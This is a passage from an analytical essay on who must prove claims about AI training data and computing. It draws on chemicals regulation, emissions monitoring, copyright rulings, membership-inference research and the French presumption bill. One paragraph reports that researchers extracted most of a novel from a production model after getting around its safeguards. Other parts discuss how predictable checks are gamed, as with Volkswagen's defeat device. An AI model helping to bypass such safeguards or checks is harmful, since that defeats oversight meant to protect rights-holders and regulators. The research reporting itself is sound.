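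ECHA first checks only that the dossier is complete. The company can then start selling, so Article 5 creates a fairly light burden of production. Later, ECHA examines the data in some dossiers more closely. Between 2008 and 2017 it examined 1,952 registrations and found important safety information missing "in the vast majority of cases", according to the Food Packaging Forum. In 2018 it checked 286 and asked for more information in 211 cases, or 74 per cent (CIRS's *ECHA Asks Registrants to Improve REACH Data Compliance*). These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because ECHA concentrates on substances it already has reason to worry about.

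In 2019, the EU raised the European Chemicals Agency's (ECHA) target for checking registration dossiers from 5 to 20 per cent. By the end of 2023, ECHA had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21 per cent of the full ones, according to JD Supra. More checking has limited value if companies can keep selling while they supply the missing data, as they generally can under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. A company caught leaving out a €500,000 study has to pay for a study it should have done anyway, so it gains from the delay however often ECHA checks.

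Companies that make the same substance normally share a dossier. CIRS's *ECHA releases 2025 annual statistics on chemical evaluations* reports that in 2025 ECHA inspected 13 dossiers from companies that had left such joint submissions and filed their own, and almost all failed. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that regulators should closely examine an AI developer that stops using a common format for its training records.

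The rule also drove some products off the market. ECHA had prepared for up to 60,000 registrations at its last big deadline, in 2018, and received about 33,000. Much of the difference may come from a bad forecast, but some companies dropped chemicals that earned less than the tests would cost.

An AI version of the rule would prohibit Moyle from releasing its model until it had filed a data list, a computing total and its test results. This requires only record-keeping. But if officials checked only for completeness, Moyle could list twenty datasets without attaching any contracts. Enforcement would also be harder than under REACH, because a foreign developer's model weights can arrive as a download. In one project, REACH inspectors made 2,603 targeted checks on imports and kept some non-compliant products out (EU Transition Pathways).

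### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The United States began with nearly the opposite approach. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies go on selling about 62,000 existing chemicals without testing them. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could require tests, it had to find that the available data were inadequate and that either the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or people were exposed to a lot of it.

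In 1988 a federal appeals court held that the EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting a risk, which is a much lower standard than a preponderance of the evidence. But the agency still needed some evidence before it could require tests, and over several decades it required them for only about 200 of these chemicals. Banning a chemical was even harder. The EPA worked on an asbestos ban for ten years, and in 1991 another appeals court struck down most of it, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome measure would fail.

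Until 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical without testing it, as long as it notified the EPA 90 days ahead and the agency did nothing. Congress then reversed that default. The EPA now has to reach a conclusion on each new chemical before production starts, and if the information is insufficient, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical until someone supplies more. It can also order tests without first finding a risk. But it still has the burden of showing that a chemical already on sale presents an unreasonable risk.

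Since the 2016 change, companies have had to wait when the EPA is late, and it has often missed its 90-day deadline. A regulator of training claims would also have to decide what happens when it misses a deadline. If Moyle's claim stands unless officials object within 90 days, a short-staffed office will accept many false claims, but if Moyle has to wait for an answer, the office will delay many true ones. The worst part of the 1976 law is easier to avoid. A regulator should be able to ask for the logs without first having to show that a figure is probably false.

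### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any chemical on a state list of those that cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business need not warn about a carcinogen if it can show that the exposure poses "no significant risk", which the state defines as at most one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. The plaintiff must still prove the exposure, but the statute then expressly gives the defendant the burden of persuasion on whether the risk is significant, unlike in *Burdine*.

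The state publishes safe daily doses for many listed chemicals, which makes proof cheaper. Without a published dose, a business may need its own study. A warning label costs very little, while a missing one can cost $2,500 a day. Some companies have removed the chemical from their products, but many others print the warning whether or not they think there is a danger.

Coffee is an extreme example of this shift in the burden of proof. Roasting produces acrylamide, a listed carcinogen. In 2018 a judge in Los Angeles ruled that Starbucks and other sellers had failed to prove that their coffee qualified for an exemption. A year later California exempted coffee after concluding that drinking it posed no significant cancer risk.

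A law on training data could go wrong in the same way. If Moyle could print "this model may have been trained on unlicensed material" instead of proving its claim about licences, so could everyone else. Suppose ten of 100 models contain pirated books. If all 100 carry the notice, the chance that a particular model contains pirated books is still 10 per cent, so a customer learns nothing from reading it.

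### Precaution and proof

People often describe laws like these as applications of the *precautionary principle*. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The principle concerns when to act under uncertainty. In terms of the formula A / (A + R), a low probability of harm can justify action if the harm would be very large.

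A rule about who must prove a fact is separate from a precautionary threshold, and either can exist without the other. Before 2016, the EPA could order tests on a suspicion of risk, which is precautionary, but it had to justify the suspicion. Conversely, a borrower who claims to have repaid a loan usually has to prove it, though that rule isn't precautionary. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 combined the two, declaring that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. REACH also combines them. Its first article cites the precautionary principle, and Article 5 makes the company supply the data.

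For Moyle, precaution is a reason to refuse release while the claim about biological-weapons tests is in doubt, but not to impose a fine for lying.

### Filling gaps with unfavourable values

American power plants that burn fossil fuels have to monitor their emissions continuously. Under the Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide, a plant needs one tradeable allowance for every ton it emits. Monitors break down, and an operator would benefit if this happened when its emissions were highest.

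Federal regulations remove that benefit by assigning a value to each missing hour. The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* raises that value as gaps get longer and the monitor's record gets less reliable. Suppose a plant's exhaust normally contains 300 parts per million of sulphur dioxide, which comes to one ton an hour. Over the last 720 hours of valid data, 90 per cent of the readings were no higher than 360, 95 per cent were no higher than 400, and the maximum was 500. The most the plant could produce is 1,500. The monitor then fails for 30 hours, during which the plant actually emits 30 tons. Allowances cost $300 each, roughly the price in 2004.

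| Hours with valid data | Value the plant must use | Tons reported | Cost of the extra tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile (360) | 36 | $1,800 |
| 90% to just under 95% | 95th percentile (400) | 40 | $3,000 |
| 80% to just under 90% | Recent maximum (500) | 50 | $6,000 |
| Under 80% | Highest possible (1,500) | 150 | $36,000 |

A plant whose monitor has worked at least 95 per cent of the time faces no penalty for short gaps. It can fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the readings just before and just after. EPA (2021) measures reliability over the last 8,760 operating hours, so a monitor can miss up to 438 of them and still qualify.

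A plant that reports emitting more tons than it has allowances for pays an automatic penalty. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, 2006) reports that in 2004 the owners of four of 3,391 units paid about $1.4 million in penalties for 465 excess tons. Buying allowances for those tons would have cost $139,500.

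The rule has caused little over-reporting because plants leave few gaps in their data. From 2015 to 2019, they measured 99.4 per cent of their hourly data, and the values most likely to overstate emissions filled about 0.26 per cent of hours (EPA 2021). Schakenbach and colleagues credit the missing-data rules and strict quality checks, though they worked for the EPA and had no comparison group.

Air monitoring in cities suggests what can happen without such a rule. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that a government monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States for similar patterns and found clusters of them in 14 metropolitan areas.

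### The same rule for a developer's logs

Suppose Moyle trains its model for 2,000 hours on about 2,800 processors. Together they could perform 10 × 10^21 operations an hour at full speed, but they average 4 × 10^21 and reach 5 × 10^21 in their busiest hour. The true total is 8 × 10^24, below the European threshold of 10^25. Some of the logs are missing, and the regulator applies the power-plant scale to the whole run.

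If 400 hours are missing, Moyle still has 80 per cent of its logs, so the regulator counts each missing hour at the rate of the busiest recorded hour. The total is 1,600 × 4 × 10^21 plus 400 × 5 × 10^21, or 8.4 × 10^24. If 401 hours are missing, Moyle drops below 80 per cent and the regulator assumes full speed for all of them. The total rises to 10.4 × 10^24, and Moyle has to meet the extra duties for models above the threshold. A smoother scale would be fairer, since one lost hour should not matter so much.

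Plants with no earlier valid data must use the highest possible concentration (J. J. Keller's *Initial missing data procedures*). Under the same rule, a developer that kept no logs would have to report 2 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times the true figure. The regulator would not have to ask why the logs were missing, whereas a court must ask before it draws an adverse inference.

Small developers might welcome this option. Schakenbach and colleagues explain that low-emitting oil and gas units can skip continuous monitoring and estimate their emissions by multiplying their fuel use by a default rate. Similarly, a university team that used 200 processors of the same type for 1,000 hours could have performed at most 7.2 × 10^23 operations. It could report that maximum, which is far below the threshold, and keep no detailed logs, as long as the regulator could confirm the number of processors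 and hours.

Regulators can substitute a high estimate for missing computing records because more computing is always worse for the developer. The EU's carbon market requires "conservative surrogate data" for gaps in emissions records for the same reason (AWAC, *Newsletter ETS n° 48*, 2022). For a missing safety test, the regulator could assume a failing score. But missing data lists have no comparable substitute. Assuming that every undocumented batch contained pirated books would turn a small gap into proof of copying. Counting those batches as unlicensed and charging a licence fee for them would be more proportionate.

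### Reports that count against their author

American factories with permits to discharge wastewater have to test it themselves, report the results and certify them under penalty of law. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, used reports from a Union Oil refinery to sue the company for 76 violations between 1979 and 1983. The trial judge excused them all, some because Union Oil blamed sampling errors.

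In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Company of California* (1987), the Ninth Circuit found the company liable for 74 of the violations and sent the other two back for more fact-finding. It held that a company "may not impeach its own reports by showing sampling error". The court reasoned that Congress had wanted to avoid long factual disputes, that citizen groups would take a considerable risk in suing if a company could later reveal that its public reports were wrong, and that allowing the excuse would reward "sloppy laboratory practices". The U.S. Supreme Court vacated the judgment because of a separate ruling on citizen suits, but the Ninth Circuit reinstated it in *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Co. of California* (1988), on condition that the Sierra Club proved that violations were continuing or likely to recur.

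Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, disagreed in *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum Corporation* (2004). A steelmaker said that a contaminated chemical in its laboratory had made it overstate its zinc discharges. The judges held that a company's report of a violation satisfies the government's burden of production but is not conclusive. They saw no reason for a company to over-report deliberately, and noted that the government can punish bad monitoring separately. They were much less sympathetic to a company that under-reports and then blames its laboratory.

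The Third Circuit's approach would suit training claims better. Engineers restart training runs after crashes, so Moyle might count some work twice and report 10.4 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 8 × 10^24. Moyle should be able to correct the mistake if it can prove the error from its logs, so it would still have a reason to keep them. Under either approach, a report is an admission only when it hurts the company that made it, so Moyle's statement that it stayed below the threshold would not help prove that it did.

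Treating reports as admissions requires only record-keeping, but it could discourage candour. The makers of Apertus volunteered that they could not filter some of their datasets by website. If such statements counted as admissions, only open developers would supply evidence against themselves. Water law limits this problem by making the reports compulsory, but it does less to address falsely low figures. *Environmental Enforcement* (1993), a report by the GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the EPA and many states could not be certain that samples were free of error or falsification.

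### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Carmakers have to show that a new model meets emissions limits before they can sell it. For years the evidence came from a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and that fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test.

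In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its cars, but they still failed on the road. In September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on the laboratory tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

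Volkswagen had the burden of proof from the start and met it with worthless evidence. Suppose that, without cheating, an emissions test passes 95 per cent of clean cars and 5 per cent of dirty ones. A pass is then 19 times as likely for a clean car as for a dirty one. If cheating software lets 95 per cent of dirty cars pass too, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and a pass is no evidence that a car is clean. A stricter standard of proof would have helped only if it had led officials to demand a different kind of test.

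Predictable checks can fail even without cheating software. Under the federal Clean Air Act, some monitors sampled city air only once every six days, on a known schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. An inspector who announced which parts of Moyle's training run to check would similarly encourage the developer to take care only with those parts.

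### Which rules need a trusted meter

A regulator could introduce most of these rules using only documents. It could require Moyle to file its records before release, make Moyle prove its claim about licences, or hold Moyle to its own reports, but none of these steps would verify the claim.

Substituting unfavourable values for missing data penalises plants for gaps, which gives them more reason to invent readings. The EPA can be this harsh because it has other ways to catch invented readings. Plants must test their monitors once or twice a year, and if a monitor reads too low, they must adjust the reported emissions upwards. Some of the EPA's field auditors bring their own instruments. The EPA also uses software to look for plants whose electricity output does not fit the heat they report.

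Hiring an outside firm to measure pollution does not ensure accurate reports. China transferred air-monitoring stations from local governments to private firms that the central government selected. Fisman, Wang and Ye found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) that local governments then bought significantly more from the firms that monitored them. The chance that a monitoring firm won such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. According to slides for the paper, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6 per cent after these purchases, while satellite measurements did not change.

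If Moyle can edit its own processor logs, a regulator that assumes the processors ran at full speed for every missing hour gives it a strong reason to forge entries. Until someone else can check the readings, it would be safer to fill gaps with the value from the busiest recorded hour and assume full speed only for developers that kept no logs.

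## Claims about training data

In a dispute over a novel, a publisher or Moyle might claim that the novel was in the training data, that it was not, that Moyle had a licence for it, or that it influenced the finished model. Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for proving another.

| Claim | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The novel was in the data | The file itself, download logs, long passages that the model recites | The model's knowledge of the plot, which it could have learned from reviews |
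| The novel was not in the data | A complete data list that Moyle hashed before training, with reruns that match it | The model's failure to recite the novel |
| Moyle had a licence | A contract that the rights-holder confirms | Anything the model writes |
| The novel influenced the model | A comparison with the same model trained without it | Proof that the novel was in the data |

Inspecting a model's weights or testing its behaviour can't show whether the text it was trained on was licensed, because a licensed copy and a pirated copy of the same text have the same effect on the model. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that regulators may have to rely on complaints from data owners.

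Influence is usually the hardest to prove. The direct test is to train the model again without the novel, which costs as much as the original run. A novel of 130,000 tokens is about one part in 100 million of a 15-trillion-token dataset, so the difference would probably be too small to detect. A publisher suing over copying may not need to prove influence, but doing so could affect the damages.

### Guessing from the model's behaviour

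An outsider who cannot see Moyle's records can still test its model by *membership inference*, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it has seen, so the simplest test measures how well the model predicts each token of a passage and flags the passage if the predictions are unusually good. But any model predicts a nursery rhyme better than a page of chemistry, so more careful tests train *reference models*, some with the passage and some without, to find out how predictable the passage is regardless of whether a model trained on it.

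The result of such a test can depend on what Moyle did, unlike the industry-wide figure in the gatecrasher puzzle. Its strength as evidence depends on two error rates. Suppose a test flags 10 per cent of used novels and 1 per cent of unused ones. A flag is then ten times as likely if Moyle used the novel (a likelihood ratio of 10). If the probability of use was 0.5 before the test, a flag raises it to 0.91, but if it was 0.05, a flag raises it only to 0.34. In the second case, if Moyle used 50 of 1,000 novels, the test would flag about five used novels and nine or ten unused ones.

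Starting from a probability of 0.05, the publisher would need a likelihood ratio above 19 to meet the preponderance standard, and at least 57 to reach a probability of 0.75. The test misses 90 per cent of used items, so a negative result is of almost no use to Moyle, lowering a probability of 0.5 only to 0.48.

### Why the false-positive rate is hard to establish

All this assumes that the test flags only 1 per cent of unused items. If the true false-positive rate is 5 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, and a flag raises a probability from 0.05 to only about 0.1.

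To measure the rate, the tester needs items that resemble the novel and that Moyle certainly did not use. Researchers have often chosen texts written after the model's training ended. But newer texts mention newer events and products, so a test may be detecting a text's age rather than its use in training. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated the "used" and "unused" texts in common benchmarks with simple methods that never consulted the model, and these methods did better than the published tests.

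Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr go further in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), arguing that a test flagging a work as training data is convincing only if it would have been unlikely to flag that work had the developer left it out. Measuring that likelihood would require retraining the same model many times without the work, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money. Running the test on other books the developer didn't use is a poor substitute, since the disputed book may be easier to predict, perhaps because reviewers often quote it.

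Testing more books does not remove this problem, because the tests share a bias. A publisher with 1,000 books would expect about 100 flags if Moyle had used them all and about ten if it had used none. But if people quote these books so widely that the test wrongly flags 8 per cent of them, the publisher would get about 80 flags even if Moyle had used none.

Results from 2025 also suggest that even well-funded tests are weak. Hayes and colleagues, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models of up to a billion parameters. In realistic conditions, their test scored a random training item above a random unused one less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Many of its decisions about individual items changed with the random choices made in training.

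The critics accept one kind of membership test, which an author has to prepare in advance. The author writes 1,000 random sentences of the same form, publishes one at random on a web page and keeps the rest secret. If a later model wasn't trained on the page, there is exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance that it predicts the published sentence best. If a model that was trained on the page would rank that sentence first half the time, the likelihood ratio is 500, and a first-place ranking raises the probability that the model was trained on the page from 0.05 to 0.96. Planted sentences like this are called *canaries*. They can't be used to test for books already published, and a developer's cleaning software may delete them as nonsense.

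### Text that a model can recite

The critics also accept long recitations as evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a page of a novel word for word unless its training data contained the text in some form.

A model can recite far more of some books than others. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could continue books in passages of 50 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce such passages at least half the time, but only 0.13 per cent of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*.

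Kadrey was one of the writers who sued Meta, and Meta did not dispute that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries for training. A model can therefore fail almost entirely to recite a book it was trained on, so a developer cannot prove that a work was left out of training by showing that its model does not repeat it.

The results also depend on how hard the tester tries. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. They recovered 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 without having to do this, but only 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. These safeguards affect how much a model will repeat, regardless of what its developer trained it on.

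A recitation is also weak evidence of where the text came from. Fans and reviewers have copied popular books across the web, so Moyle's model might reproduce a chapter that Moyle never took from a pirate library. Shen and colleagues add that models can assemble a text from fragments even when the data contains no run of words from it longer than a chosen length. A developer could therefore search its data for exact matches, find none and still have trained on close paraphrases.

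### GEMA v. OpenAI

In November 2025, a Munich regional court ruled on a lawsuit against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers. GEMA had sued over nine well-known song lyrics that versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT reproduced. According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, OpenAI replied that its models hold only statistical knowledge and that users' prompts were responsible for any infringement.

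Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that both sides agreed OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. They disputed whether the finished models contained copies, and the court held that they did. The models produced the lyrics when simply asked for the words of a named song, and the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. GEMA did not have to identify which parameters held the lyrics.

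European copyright law has an exception for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court applied this exception to copying during the preparation of training data but not to memorisation in the model. It ordered OpenAI to pay damages and to disclose which data it had used and what it had earned from the model (SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025)). The ruling is not final, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at Munich's higher regional court.

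Because OpenAI conceded that it had used the lyrics, the ruling is only indirect authority on how to prove use. A court could apply the same reasoning about coincidence where a developer denies using the work. The publisher would still have to address the possibility that Moyle's model learned the passage from other websites, at least if the claim concerned a pirated file. The American court in Kadrey's case treated memorisation differently. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that the American court did not consider whether the weights were themselves copies, and discussed recitation only as a possible threat to the market for the books.

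In the United States, authors have also obtained direct evidence. Shen and colleagues mention a court ruling that let data owners inspect a developer's training data, but searching that data for exact strings would again miss paraphrases and translations.

### Why nobody can check the published summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets. Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies behind such rules, each a gap between what a law is meant to do and what it does.

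The *specification gap* is the difference between what a law aims to achieve and the information it requires. A novelist who wants to know whether Moyle used her book needs a yes-or-no answer about that book. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and no current policy they examined requires it. California instead requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include any copyrighted material. Since copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work, the answer for a large collection of web pages will almost always be yes.

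The *enforcement gap* is the lack of any way to ensure that the disclosures are accurate. Someone with access only to the finished model cannot confirm how many items it was trained on, whether the people in the data consented, or what the developer paid its data workers. Even with a full data list, outsiders would still need to check whether Moyle used everything on the list and whether it listed everything it used. They can test the first by comparing how well the model predicts listed and unlisted texts. The second is much harder to test because they have to guess what is missing. If Moyle ran a search service for authors, they would also have to trust its answers until someone inspected the data behind them.

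California's law names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general can probably sue under the state's unfair competition law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. An honest summary of the training data might help a publisher sue for far more, so a developer may find it cheaper to disclose too little.

Campaigners often compare data summaries to nutrition labels, which Shen and colleagues consider a discouraging precedent. When the FDA sampled products at random in 1994, it found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The responsible agencies later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Yet a laboratory can check a nutrition label by testing the food, which is easier than checking a data summary.

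The *impact gap* is the gap between disclosure and any resulting change in what developers do. Moyle could list thousands of sources in no useful order, or describe them only as "publicly available online content". Customers who object to the use of copyrighted text also have no alternative if every good model uses it.

Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require unverifiable disclosures only if they also create the means to verify them. That is sensible, but abolishing the summaries in the meantime would be a mistake. A published summary commits Moyle to a definite statement, which evidence from a former employee or a court order may later prove false. The AI Office can also ask for the documents behind the summary, and the proofs made during training would link a data list to a particular model.

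### The European Parliament's presumption

Some legislators would rather make developers bear the consequences of poor disclosure. In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 10 March, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption that a developer has used protected works. The presumption would apply to any generative model or system on the EU market whose provider had not "fully complied" with the resolution's transparency duties. It would cover both training and the use of works when a system answers questions, for example by looking up news articles.

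The resolution's central requirement is an itemised list of all copyright-protected content used for training, wherever in the world the training took place. It suggests that the EU's intellectual property office could act as an intermediary and notify rights-holders. If a rights-holder won in court, whether through the presumption or with other evidence, the provider would pay all reasonable and proportionate legal costs. The resolution has no matching rule for developers that win.

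None of this is law, since the Parliament can only ask the Commission for a proposal. The trigger for the presumption is also too broad, because it depends entirely on missing documentation. A publisher would need no sign that Moyle had used its book. If Moyle's list omitted one photograph, the presumption could apply to every novel in Europe. A perfect list may be impossible, because copyright needs no registration and nobody can look up the status of each of several billion web pages. The Parliament's preamble is more cautious and refers to a presumption "under certain conditions". One sensible condition would be that the missing records concern the kind of work in dispute.

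### The French bill

On 8 April 2026, the French Senate unanimously adopted the *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels*. Laure Darcos and other senators had introduced the bill in December 2025, after talks between rights-holders and AI companies failed. Under its single article, a court in any civil dispute would presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work if an *indice* (a piece of circumstantial evidence) made that use *vraisemblable*, or plausible. The evidence could concern the system's development, deployment or output. The provider could rebut the presumption, which would also apply to pending lawsuits.

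Before the vote, the Senate's president asked the Conseil d'État, which advises on legislation, for its opinion. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* (2026) found no constitutional or treaty obstacle to the bill. EU law leaves the rules of evidence, including the standard of proof, largely to member states. The opinion stresses that the bill would create a presumption of use, not of infringement. Moyle could still argue that the text and data mining exception allowed it to use the novel.

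The opinion lists the system's responses, technical analyses, scientific articles and a developer's public admissions as possible evidence. Facts that emerge from disclosure in foreign courts would also count, so documents from an American lawsuit could help a French author. A single indication could be enough. The Conseil d'État interprets "plausible" less strictly against developers than the wording suggests. It expects judges to weigh the evidence from both sides, without placing the whole burden of proof on either, and to order an expert examination if necessary, with protection for trade secrets.

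Suppose the publisher's only evidence is the flag that raised the probability of use from 0.05 to 0.34. A judge might well find the claim plausible. The publisher would lose under the usual rule, but under the bill Moyle would lose unless it could rebut the claim. If Moyle had a complete, hashed list of its training data that did not include the novel, it should win easily. If it had deleted the list, it would probably lose, even though it more likely than not had not used the novel.

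The bill has made little progress since April. On 12 May, the leaders of the National Assembly's party groups left it off the agenda for a cross-party week in June (ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly*, 2026). The Assembly's culture committee approved it unchanged a few weeks later (Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels*, 2026). A left-wing group then put it on the agenda for 11 June, but deputies filed more than a hundred amendments and never reached it. An authors' society blamed the former prime minister Gabriel Attal for an organised "abandonment", according to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026). The Socialists tried again in November. The committee voted for a compromise amendment on the 18th, and the far-right National Rally responded with a series of changes to it (Burnod's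 *PPL Darcos*, 2026). The next day the Assembly ran out of time to examine the bill (Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

### The arguments over the presumptions

Rights-holders argue that they cannot prove what happened on a company's private computers. *Vote transpartisan de la proposition de loi IA au Sénat* (2026), a statement from the performers' society Adami, calls the bill an essential tool for ending the "plundering" of protected works. The Senate's summary, *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*, also presents the bill as a response to the failed talks. Developers who expected to lose lawsuits would have more reason to buy licences. ActuIA reports that 81 cultural and media organisations supported the bill.

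Industry groups warn that some models could be withdrawn from France, but Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026) notes that they gave no example. Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, opposes the bill on grounds of competitiveness and technological sovereignty and would prefer a tax. A tax would largely avoid the problem of proof, because nobody would have to show which works a company had used. But it would also charge developers that had bought licences, unless they could prove they had those licences.

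The lawyer Alexandre Rudoni makes the most serious legal objection in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026). He argues that no developer can show that one work played no part in a model with billions of parameters, and that the bill would encourage speculative lawsuits. But Moyle could search its data list instead of the parameters, if it kept one. The objection is much stronger for models trained before developers had to keep such lists, and the bill would apply to those models even in pending cases. Rudoni also asks why a presumption is necessary if a claimant can already request an expert examination. But an expert can examine only the records that exist, and the presumption determines who loses when records are missing.

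Several deputies tried to raise the bill's standard of proof. Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N° 2*, called it particularly low and asked for several serious and consistent pieces of evidence. Kasbarian (2026), in *Amendement N° 56*, wanted the law to state that similarity between a model's output and a work is not enough. That is reasonable when the output is a song in the same style as the work, but it should not stop a chapter recited from the work from counting as evidence.

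The committee rejected two proposals from Eric Bothorel. *Amendement N°AC9* (2026) would have removed the presumption for any provider that met the AI Act's transparency duties. Outsiders cannot check the public summaries, so a false one might have protected Moyle until someone exposed it. *Amendement N° AC6* (2026) would have required all three of the following: similarity between the work and the declared or identifiable training data, a model able to reproduce characteristic parts of the work, and no documentation that the developer had excluded the work. The first condition would have rewarded developers for declaring as little as possible. Without it, the amendment would have been a good compromise, because it combined a real sign that the work was used with a failure to keep records.

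### Training on a rival's outputs

Developers also accuse each other of taking data. *Distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's terms of use, for example, prohibit customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. Shen and colleagues point out that such terms face legal challenges, partly because it is unclear whether copyright applies to outputs.

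On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

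Some of the public evidence comes from companies that say they are victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax. Anthropic said that the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that it had identified the companies from internet addresses and other technical data. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic holds the account logs.

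Even complete logs would show only that someone collected the answers. The claim that a company then trained on them needs separate evidence, and the records that could settle it are in China. The purpose and pattern of the requests may make training very likely, since few customers need millions of worked solutions. It is even harder to establish how much the answers helped. At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million answers come to 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token dataset. That amount would hardly matter in pretraining, but it could matter a great deal in later stages, where developers use far fewer examples.

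A model's behaviour is often poor evidence of distillation. In late 2024, users noticed that a DeepSeek model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. The web was already full of ChatGPT's answers, so training on ordinary web pages could have had the same effect. American developers could get better evidence by *watermarking* their outputs, which means making a model favour certain words in a secret pattern. A rival model trained on enough of those outputs may pick up the pattern. Because the developer chooses the pattern at random, it can calculate how often a model that was not trained on its outputs would match it by chance, as an author can with a canary. A match would not show whether the rival bought the answers through fraudulent accounts or found them on the web.

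## Claims about the amount and place of computing

Moyle says that it trained its model in Ireland with fewer than 10^25 operations. Developers estimate such totals instead of counting every operation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common methods. One is the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The other starts from the hardware:

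operations = number of processors × seconds of use × top speed × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the processors' average speed as a share of their top speed. It is usually well below 100 per cent because processors often have to wait for data or for each other.

Moyle's 2,800 processors ran for 2,000 hours. Each can perform 989 trillion operations a second, the speed the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip. At full speed they would have performed about 2.0 × 10^25 operations. Moyle puts utilisation at 40 per cent, so it reports 8.0 × 10^24. If utilisation was really 51 per cent, the total was 1.02 × 10^25 and Moyle crossed the threshold.

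Utilisation is easy to get wrong. Some monitoring software reports the share of time a processor was busy, which can exceed 90 per cent while the arithmetic runs at 40 per cent of top speed. Engineers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can add up to a third to the operations performed. The Commission leaves this repeated work out of the total, so an accurate meter could record 1.07 × 10^25 operations for a run that legally counts as 8.0 × 10^24.

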